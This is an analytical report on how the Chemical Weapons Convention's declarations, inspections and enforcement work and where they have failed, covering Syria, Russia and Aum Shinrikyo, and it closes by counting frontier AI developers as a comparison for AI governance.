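Under the Convention, a chemical is toxic if its effect on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Standfield (2021) points out in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this definition is loose and covers many ordinary industrial products. To avoid banning them all, the treaty makes a chemical's legality depend on the owner's purpose and on whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and it also applies to the ingredients for making toxic chemicals.

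Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Governments may also use toxic chemicals for testing gas masks and other protective equipment, for law enforcement, and for military purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

The condition about quantity gives inspectors something to check. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some ballpoint inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. If an ink maker bought 40 tonnes last year, sold ink containing 12 tonnes and has 3 tonnes in storage, 25 tonnes are unexplained. The company may have kept poor records or resold some of its stock, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone made a weapon. But officials can ask where the 25 tonnes went, and the company can't answer just by saying that it makes ink.

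The ban also applies to chemicals on no list. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three lists, yet it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns. A new nerve agent is illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if no one outside the laboratory knows its formula. The lists, called schedules, only set out what governments and companies must report. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* describes a simplified amendment procedure that lets the parties add chemicals, move them between schedules or remove them. In 2019 the parties used it to add the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had nearly killed a former Russian spy in England the year before.

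### The three schedules and the plants outside them

Schedule 1 lists chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. A party may have no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In 2025 Britain licensed 11 organisations to handle them, only two of which could produce them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

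Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that can help to make weapons but also have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Companies that make, process or consume these chemicals must declare them, so the Convention applies to some users, unlike the Montreal Protocol's limits.

Schedule 3 chemicals can also help to make weapons, but industry produces them in bulk. They include phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and triethanolamine, which is used in detergents and cosmetics. Producers must declare their plants, and governments must report imports and exports, but a shampoo factory that buys triethanolamine doesn't have to declare anything. The Convention therefore controls these chemicals on the supply side, much as the Montreal Protocol controls ozone-depleting substances, probably because in both cases there are too many users to monitor.

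Most declared plants are "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make organic chemicals (most carbon compounds) but none of the scheduled ones. The OPCW monitors them because some could make weapons or their ingredients. A plant that makes pesticides in small batches, for example, may have reactors, pipes and safety equipment that could also be used to make a nerve agent. The treaty leaves out plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

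The less dangerous a chemical is, the larger the amount that triggers a declaration. The table gives the main thresholds in the Verification Annex, the part of the Convention that sets out how declarations and inspections work.

| Category | Yearly amount that triggers a plant declaration | Yearly amount that makes a plant liable to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at facilities for protective purposes; over 100 grams at research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities | Same as for declaration |
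| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| OCPF | Over 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or over 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

The lower OCPF threshold exists because nerve agents contain phosphorus, often with fluorine or sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that handles these elements is more likely to have suitable equipment and experienced staff.

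Tonnage is still a crude measure of risk. The owner of a large plant that makes urea all year has to declare it, even though much of the plant would have to be rebuilt to make anything else. A small contract manufacturer that changes products every week may be far better suited to making weapons, but it doesn't have to declare anything if it makes only 150 tonnes a year of chemicals containing none of the three elements. The thresholds spare thousands of small companies the paperwork, but they also exempt some of the most adaptable plants.

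Scheduled chemicals are also concentrated in fewer states than the chemical industry as a whole. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states with plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. By a count of its entries, 32 states expected to have declarable Schedule 2 plants and 26 expected to have Schedule 3 plants. Ninety states declared some relevant plant or activity for 2024. In Britain, 66 organisations declared OCPFs in 2025, nine declared Schedule 2 plants, one declared a Schedule 1 facility and none declared a Schedule 3 plant.

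### One plant, from its records to the inspection report

Suppose a British company made 400 tonnes of an unlisted, phosphorus-containing flame retardant in 2025. The company knows the amount from the production records it keeps for its own accounts. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires it to report to Britain's national authority, a government office that every party to the convention must have in some form. The company enters the information in a secure online database.

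The national authority combines the reports from all British companies and sends them to the OPCW through an encrypted exchange system. It has 90 days from the end of the year, so the deadline for reports on 2025 was 31 March 2026. Companies that handle scheduled chemicals must also forecast their activities for the next year, but OCPFs report only past activities.

The OPCW learns little from an OCPF declaration. It gives the site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants there, and a broad production range such as "under 1,000 tonnes". It doesn't have to name the specific chemicals made there, so inspectors may not know exactly what the company makes until they arrive.

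If the OPCW selects the site, it must notify the British government at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive, compared with at least 48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant. In five days an operator could move some drums and clean a reactor, but it would be much harder to remove specialised equipment or invent several years of consistent records.

The visit begins with a briefing from the company on its processes and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the plant, including the areas where staff store raw materials, mix chemicals and treat waste. They check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. They might ask about ventilation or protective equipment that making a flame retardant would not require, or about a purchase of raw materials too large for the plant's output.

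Inspectors have weaker rights at an OCPF than at a Schedule 2 plant. They can see its records only if they and the government's representatives agree that this would help. The inspection can last up to 24 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it, compared with 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant.

Inspectors may also ask for samples, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. The team can analyse the samples on site with portable equipment that separates a mixture and identifies its components. If the results remain in doubt, the OPCW can send samples to independent laboratories that have passed its tests. Inspectors took samples at one of the three British OCPFs they visited in 2025.

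Before leaving, the team discusses its preliminary findings with company and government representatives. It must complete a factual report within ten days, and the government can add comments. A wrong production range may only require a corrected declaration. More serious unresolved issues go to the OPCW's Director-General and can reach its Executive Council, a committee of 41 states. Britain had five inspections in 2025, including one of old chemical weapons, and all ended without unresolved issues.

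### Trade secrets and industry's part in the design

During the negotiations, chemical companies worried about the cost of inspections, interruptions to production and the loss of business secrets. Negotiators consulted them regularly, according to Standfield, and wrote several protections into the treaty. Under "managed access", a host can cover equipment, hide documents unrelated to chemical weapons or limit where inspectors go, as long as it offers other ways to answer the inspectors' questions. A Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW classifies, stores and shares what it learns.

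Inspectors can analyse chemical samples without exposing a plant's secrets. Their software compares a sample with a database of scheduled and related chemicals. In its "blinded" mode it reports only the matches, so the team can check for sarin without learning the recipe for a new pesticide. But this mode would also hide a new nerve agent that was not yet in the database, even though the general purpose criterion would make that agent illegal.

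Industry also helped test the procedures. In the late 1980s governments began trial inspections at working chemical plants in their own countries. Companies learned from these trials what a visit would involve, and negotiators learned which rules were impractical. In 1989 officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where the industry publicly supported a ban. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body that had counted the world's CFC production, later urged the US Senate to approve the Convention.

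The association had a commercial reason as well as a public one to support ratification. The Convention forbids parties to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, so American companies would have lost customers if their government had stayed out. The same kind of pressure worked on China's refrigerator makers under the Montreal Protocol. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, four days before it took effect.

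Olson's theory implies that thousands of companies would find it harder to organise than nineteen CFC producers. But most large chemical companies already belonged to trade associations, whose dues they paid to get other services, and a few associations could speak for all of them. The Convention also required much less of these companies than the Montreal Protocol did of DuPont. They could keep making almost everything they sold, so they needed no substitute products, but they had to accept paperwork and an occasional visit. Company representatives still meet national authorities every year, and the eleventh meeting was in Doha in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

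### How many plants inspectors visit

Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Travel restrictions reduced the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The OPCW's budget for 2024 and 2025 gives two different figures for 2022, 160 and 180 (OPCW, 2023). It also set a temporary target of 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at OCPFs. The OPCW (2025) reports that it met the overall target in 2024, though the split between types of facility differed slightly from the plan.

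| Category | 2019 | 2021 | 2024, planned | 2024, completed | Average inspector-days per visit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 22 | 49 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 169 | 38 | 130 | 137 | 8 |
| Total | 241 | 80 | 200 | 200 | 11 |

Between 2019 and 2024 the OPCW kept the number of inspections the same for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedules 1 and 2, so all 41 of the visits it cut were to Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. OCPFs still received two-thirds of the visits in 2024, but only about half of the inspectors' time.

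In 2023 the parties expected to return to 241 inspections in 2026, but the budget they adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). In a statement to the same meeting, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation argued that 241 would only restore the earlier level and suggested paying for it with money left over from 2024. The UK government also welcomed the planned return in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. The 2027 figure was preliminary, however, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's papers, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists a new draft budget for 2027 from October 2026.

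Travel and similar expenses are a small part of the cost of inspections. The OPCW expected to spend about €3.3 million on flights, allowances, interpreters, equipment transport and meeting rooms for its 200 inspections in 2024, or roughly €16,400 each. OCPF inspections averaged about €13,000, so 41 more would have added €530,000 to a budget of €80 million. Salaries cost far more. The organisation had posts for 103 people on its inspection teams, who also train, investigate alleged attacks and check the destruction of old weapons. High inflation and late payments by member states made this work harder to fund. When the parties adopted the 2026 budget, 32 of them were behind on their contributions.

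### The chance that inspectors visit a given plant

If inspectors choose m of N plants at random each year, a plant's chance of at least one visit within t years is

1 − (1 − m/N)^t

The chance of a visit in one year is m/N, so the chance of avoiding one is 1 − m/N. Raising this to the power t gives the chance of avoiding a visit for t years in a row.

Inspectors could visit about 4,000 OCPFs worldwide. At the 2024 rate of 137 visits a year, each plant has a 3.4 per cent chance (137/4,000) of being inspected in a given year. The next table compares this with the chance at the 2019 rate of 169 visits.

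| OCPF visits a year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 3.4% | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 169 | 4.2% | 19% | 35% | 58% |

A plant could therefore easily go 20 years without a visit. Assuming a different number of plants changes the odds, but not enough to alter this conclusion. At the 2024 rate, the chance of a visit within ten years would be 37 per cent with 3,000 plants and 24 per cent with 5,000.

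More producers make the treaty more expensive to verify, but they need not make an agreement impossible, as they might in Barrett's model. If 4,000 plants became 8,000 and the number of inspections stayed the same, a plant's chance of being inspected within ten years would fall from 29 to 16 per cent. The OPCW would need twice as many OCPF inspections to restore it.

British records provide a check on these calculations. Over the ten years to 2025, inspectors visited British OCPFs 40 times, and an average of 77 organisations a year declared such plants. If each organisation had one site, the chance of a visit was 5.2 per cent a year, or 41 per cent over the decade. This is higher than the worldwide estimate, even though the period includes the pandemic.

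### Weighted selection

One reason for the difference is that the OPCW is more likely to select some OCPFs for inspection than others. The Verification Annex requires weighted random selection that takes account of a fair geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. It also allows for proposals from the parties. A flexible plant that works with phosphorus can therefore have a higher chance of selection than one that makes only urea.

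Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 plants are flexible and the OPCW gives each of them three times the weight of the others. The total weight is 1,000 × 3 + 3,000 × 1 = 6,000. With 137 visits a year, a flexible plant's yearly chance of a visit is about 137 × 3/6,000, or 6.9 per cent, and each of the others has a chance of 2.3 per cent. Over ten years, the chances are 51 per cent for a flexible plant and 21 per cent for the others. In this example, the OPCW doubles the yearly chance of a visit to the riskier plants without hiring anyone, but only if it can identify them from the brief information in their declarations.

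The treaty also limits how many visits one country must accept. The yearly limit for Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs combined is three visits plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 50 sites can receive five visits a year, so each site has, on average, at most a 10 per cent chance of being visited. A country with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, so the chance is at most 2 per cent. Over ten years, the average chance of at least one visit is at most 65 per cent in the first country and 18 per cent in the second.

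This matters most for China, which has the world's largest chemical industry. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. That is an average of about 18 a year since 1997, including visits to scheduled plants that the limit of 20 doesn't cover. Under the Convention's rules, having thousands of plants in one country lowers the chance that inspectors will visit any one of them. The concentration of CFC production in China, by contrast, helped the Montreal Protocol because one agreement could close most of the remaining plants.

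### Why a visit may find nothing

Inspectors can visit a plant and miss a violation. If they had a 50 per cent chance of recognising a violation at each plant they visited, the ten-year chance of catching a given violator would fall from 29 to 16 per cent, the same as if the number of plants had doubled.

Timing could reduce the chance of detection much further. Suppose a flexible plant makes a banned chemical for three weeks a year and its usual products for the other 49. If all the evidence disappeared at the end of each run, inspectors would have to arrive during those three weeks, and the chance of that happening at least once in ten years is only about 2 per cent. This is probably too pessimistic, because residues, waste and purchase records can last much longer than a production run. For a plant with average weight, the chance of detection therefore lies between 2 per cent and an upper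 limit of 29 per cent, which assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation.

A cheating government would also have reasons to avoid declared plants. It could use a military site or an undeclared building, where routine inspections never happen. Routine inspections are better at deterring misuse of declared plants than at finding secret ones, and the negotiators added challenge inspections for suspected sites elsewhere.

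### Late declarations and the burden on Britain

Even at declared plants, the system depends on governments sending complete information on time. By the 31 March 2026 deadline, 66 states had declared relevant plants or activities for 2025, and six more had reported that they had none. For 2024, 69 states declared on time and 21 were late. Belgium's declaration was one day late, and Kuwait's arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year after it was due.

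Most of the delays do not look like attempts to hide weapons. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that half of the 20 late declarations for 2023 arrived within 30 days of the deadline. The number of late declarations reached 48 for 2003, fell to eight for 2018 and has since risen again. Governments are more punctual about the most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their plans for 2026.

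Missing declarations are more serious than late ones. The OPCW asked eight states that had declared plants or activities for 2022 why they had sent nothing for 2023. Some may have had nothing left to declare. One party, Tonga, had not made its first declaration by the end of 2024. The OPCW noticed these gaps by checking states against their earlier declarations or the list of parties. That method can't reveal a new plant that a government has never declared.

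A country with a capable administration can manage the work. Britain's national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, most of which run no plant that the OPCW could inspect. In 2025, 253 organisations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which the authority adds up into national totals. Britain sets no minimum amount for these reports, so even small users and traders may have to file one. The totals help the OPCW compare one country's exports with another's imports, much as the Montreal Protocol's licensing system does for CFCs.

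Inspectors visited three British industrial plants that year, or about one for every 117 organisations that supplied information. Their other two visits were to a government defence laboratory. Most companies just fill in a form once a year. The number of organisations declaring OCPFs has also fallen, from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, so the burden on British industry has shrunk with the number of producers.

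## What chemical weapons inspections have achieved and missed

The forms and factory visits in Britain serve one of the Convention's two purposes, preventing new chemical weapons. The other purpose, destroying existing weapons, involved far fewer actors. Eight states declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. By July 2023 they had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agent, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction.

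### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States almost 28,000, together about 94 per cent of the total. Six other states held the rest. Chemical weapons were therefore even more concentrated than CFCs, at least when counted by state. A deal between two states could cover nearly all the declared stocks, and the two governments had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of what they had.

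Destruction was slow even though few states possessed chemical weapons. The Convention set a deadline of April 2007, which the parties could extend to April 2012. Albania, South Korea and India had finished by 2009. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years after the final deadline, and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after it. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and relied on foreign help to build its destruction plants. In the United States, residents near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army look for other methods. The last two American plants began work only in 2015 and 2019.

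Neither country seems to have used the delay to keep its declared weapons. Inspectors were present while the destruction plants were running and could count the shells and rockets going in. This is the easiest kind of verification, because the owner presents the weapons and wants credit for destroying them. The total of 72,304 tonnes excludes anything a party hid and anything held by North Korea, which never joined the convention and which many governments believe has a large stockpile.

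### What a clean industrial record proves

As far as is publicly known, none of the OPCW's nearly 5,000 industry inspections has uncovered a weapons programme. The problems inspectors report are mostly errors in declarations, such as a plant that a company failed to list or a production figure in the wrong range.

This record rules out less than it might seem to. At the 2024 rate of visits, if inspectors recognise half of the violations at the OCPFs they visit, each offending plant has an 84 per cent chance of going undetected for ten years. The chance that every offending plant goes undetected is 0.84 raised to the power of the number of such plants.

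| Plants secretly making weapons | Chance that inspectors find none of them in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 3% |

Ten years of inspections without a discovered violation would therefore be good evidence against widespread cheating, since inspectors would probably have caught at least one of 20 offenders. It would be almost no evidence against cheating at one or two plants, and a government that wanted nerve agent would need only one. The inspections may also have deterred some governments from misusing civilian plants, but the inspection results would be the same if those governments had never considered it.

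### Syria's false declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria joined the Convention weeks later, under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Other countries removed and destroyed the chemicals Syria had declared, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list.

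Syria's declaration was incomplete. Early on, inspectors found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. President Bashar al-Assad's government then amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, as Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* reports. Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons, attacking the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and dropping chlorine on Douma in 2018.

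In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report, shows how much they had missed. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but by May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. Of the 26 problems it had raised about the declaration since 2014, 19 remained open.

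That month a team visiting undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 munitions and writes that the OPCW has now confirmed a deliberate fraud. The OPCW itself says more cautiously that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". But it is hard to see how a government could have forgotten so many weapons.

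Syria has since declared another production facility and another chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors were still finding suspicious equipment in early November.

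Inspections in Syria have still run into problems despite the government's cooperation. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders near Aleppo. Security problems helped delay the OPCW's visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that the cylinders had been taken away on 24 December and destroyed by a local scrapyard. More than a dozen large storage containers at the same site were empty. In March the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria for several weeks because of the US-Israeli war with Iran.

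Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible. The government has handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*), which may be more useful than site visits. Inspectors knew for more than a decade that the declaration was wrong, but they could not show what was missing until the people who had hidden it lost power.

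### Russia's nerve agents and the war in Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

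In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a Novichok nerve agent in his blood that was not on the Convention's lists, even after the 2019 additions. Germany and its allies blamed the Russian state, as Britain had for the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks and has never declared a Novichok programme.

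These attacks needed very little material. A state laboratory could make enough for either one without an industrial plant, so inspecting every chemical factory in Russia might have found nothing.

The reported use in Ukraine is on a much larger scale. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that Russian troops were using both chloropicrin and tear gas as "standard practice", often to drive soldiers from trenches into the open. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), an Indian institute's digest of press reports, also includes the Kremlin's reply that such accusations are "baseless". The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian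 side of the front, but the experts who handled them had no mandate to decide who had fired it.

Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. In November 2026 it was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to examine its evidence, according to the Russian state media report *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (Sputnik, 2026). That month the other parties kept Russia off the Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, according to *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. Russia received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia.

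### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The negotiators designed challenge inspections for cases like these. The accusing party can name any site, and sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and the Executive Council. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 members, so an accused state would need unusually broad support to block a request legally. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

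The host of a challenge inspection has a better chance of blocking the inspectors on the ground. It gets as little as 12 hours' notice before they land. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. During that time they can check vehicles leaving the site, but they can't see what happens indoors. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours, and the host can use managed access to limit what they see, as it can in a routine inspection.

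A government can also refuse an inspection. Refusal would breach the Convention, but the OPCW cannot force entry and can only refer the matter to the parties and the United Nations. United States law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security.

No party has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, most likely because an inspection that found nothing would help the accused. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site has made weapons, and thinks inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if it had. The overall chance of finding proof is then only 40 per cent. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 67 per cent chance that the site made weapons, but the accused can tell everyone that the OPCW has cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and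 can expect a demand to inspect one of its own military sites in return.

Governments have used milder procedures instead of challenge inspections. After Navalny's poisoning, 45 parties put formal questions to Russia, which answered with questions of its own. The longer nobody requests a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request would look. The possibility of one may still deter some cheating, since no government can be certain that its rivals will never request one, but it evidently did not deter Syria or Russia.

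### Investigating attacks after they happen

In practice the OPCW has relied on investigating attacks. A state that believes it has suffered one can ask for technical help, as Britain did after the Salisbury attack, and independent laboratories then identify the chemical. In Syria, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether attacks had taken place, but not who was responsible. A joint OPCW-UN team investigated who was responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

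The parties then moved the work to a body where no country has a veto. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team within the OPCW. The team uses witness accounts, laboratory results, munition remains and flight records to work out who carried out an attack. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

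The team's fifth report shows how precise such work can be. On 1 October 2016, a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on a cave system near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people the investigators could name and dozens more. The investigators identified the airbase the helicopter came from and the unit that controlled it, the Tiger Forces, according to the OPCW's February 2026 report on Syria. But they published these findings in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack.

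Attribution therefore did little to protect people in Kafr Zeita, though prosecutors can use its findings. Syria had 18 suspects in custody by September 2026. The team's mandate also covers only Syria. When Ukraine asked in July 2025 for a similar investigation, then Director-General Fernando Arias invited it to discuss the proposal with the other members, a majority of whom might have to agree.

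### Whether the number of plants caused these failures

Governments and their armed forces committed the main known violations since 1997. Syria's programme centred on a state research institute, and the nerve agents used in Salisbury and Siberia most likely came from a state laboratory. Even if four companies had made all the world's industrial chemicals, governments could still have run secret sites, and inspectors would have had no right to enter them without a challenge inspection.

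Obstacles to enforcement also came from a few states. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and is itself accused of breaking the treaty. It would have had the same veto if the world had fewer chemical plants. Wasil takes Russia's conduct as a warning for agreements on AI, which would also depend on the cooperation of the most powerful countries.

Having many producers did make materials easier to get. A government that wants to use chlorine as a weapon can get it almost anywhere, because so many countries treat water with it. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, but farmers use it to fumigate soil and several countries produce it. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The chemicals included a solvent that can be used to make sarin. Nobody showed that these shipments ended up in weapons, but a buyer with hundreds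 of suppliers to choose from has a better chance of finding one that is careless about licences.

The list of known violators may also be misleading. Syria and Russia came under suspicion mainly because people were poisoned, and a government or company that made a nerve agent and kept it in storage would probably not be on the list. The evidence supports the claim that secret state programmes caused the known failures. It can't show that there are no violators among the thousands of civilian plants, because the chance of finding a single one is so low.

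### Aum Shinrikyo and small private producers

The best reason to worry about small producers is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that made and used sarin before the Convention took effect. With trained chemists and a great deal of money, it began production in 1993. It bought equipment and ingredients through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji that was supposed to produce about 70 tonnes. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they punctured bags of it on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

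Aum fell far short of its plans. Its large plant never worked properly, and its chemists hurriedly made the sarin for the subway attack in a smaller laboratory, at only about 30 per cent purity. The attack at Ghouta killed more than sixty times as many people as Aum's attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined. Making a nerve agent in quantity was evidently still difficult for a private group, even one with millions of dollars to spend. But Aum came close enough to show that states are not the only possible producers. Islamic State later showed this too, as OPCW investigators found that it had used chemical weapons in Syria.

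Routine inspections would probably not have caught Aum, because the sect would never have declared its plant. Its front companies could also have bought Schedule 3 ingredients inside Japan without filing a declaration. The Convention relies on governments to police private groups, and each government must make the ban part of its criminal law and enforce it.

Japan had good police but acted too late to stop Aum's attack on the subway. Neighbours complained of strange smells from the sect's compound in July 1994, and by November the police had found a residue of sarin production in soil nearby. They were still preparing a large raid when Aum attacked, and they raided the sect two days later.

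## How many producers of frontier AI there are and what adds to them

The number of frontier AI producers depends on how capable a model must be before its maker counts, because AI firms differ widely in what they can build. In late 2026 the count ranges from three firms to several dozen, depending on that threshold. Producers of chemical weapons have also differed in capability. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, could make sarin, but not in the purity or quantity it had planned.

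### Firms and states near the frontier

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three firms in the contest for the best model, all American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four more American companies (xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) build their own models.

China has more firms, but no clear leader. Gul names 15 that maintain their own models and thinks dozens can build competitive ones. Some came from other industries. Xiaomi sells over a hundred products, Meituan delivers food, and DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a growing number of Chinese companies near the top among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

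Gul's list includes both strong and weaker developers. It is based partly on popularity on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where a cheap model can sell well without being the best. Even so, 22 firms on the list train their own models, 15 Chinese and seven American. That is slightly more than the 19 producers still reporting CFC production in 1981.

Counting by state gives a much smaller number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's latest AI Index counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Two states are therefore the main producers near the frontier, whereas at least 15 countries had CFC producers.

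### Fixed and moving thresholds

Regulators often sort AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025, set the threshold at 10^26.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above the European threshold. A count of the entries shows that 12 firms made them: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral in France and the oil company Aramco in Saudi Arabia. That fits "about a dozen", the popular figure for the number of CFC makers.

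| Training compute | Date of count | Models | Firms and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP | May 2025 | At least 324 | No count |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, possibly up to 22 more | 12 firms in 4 states |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 2 | 2 firms in 1 state |

The two models in the last row are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. A newer count is hard to make because developers publish so little. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 (July 2025) as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its capability table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026.

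Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But it forecasts that only 11 models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds the same pattern. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year.

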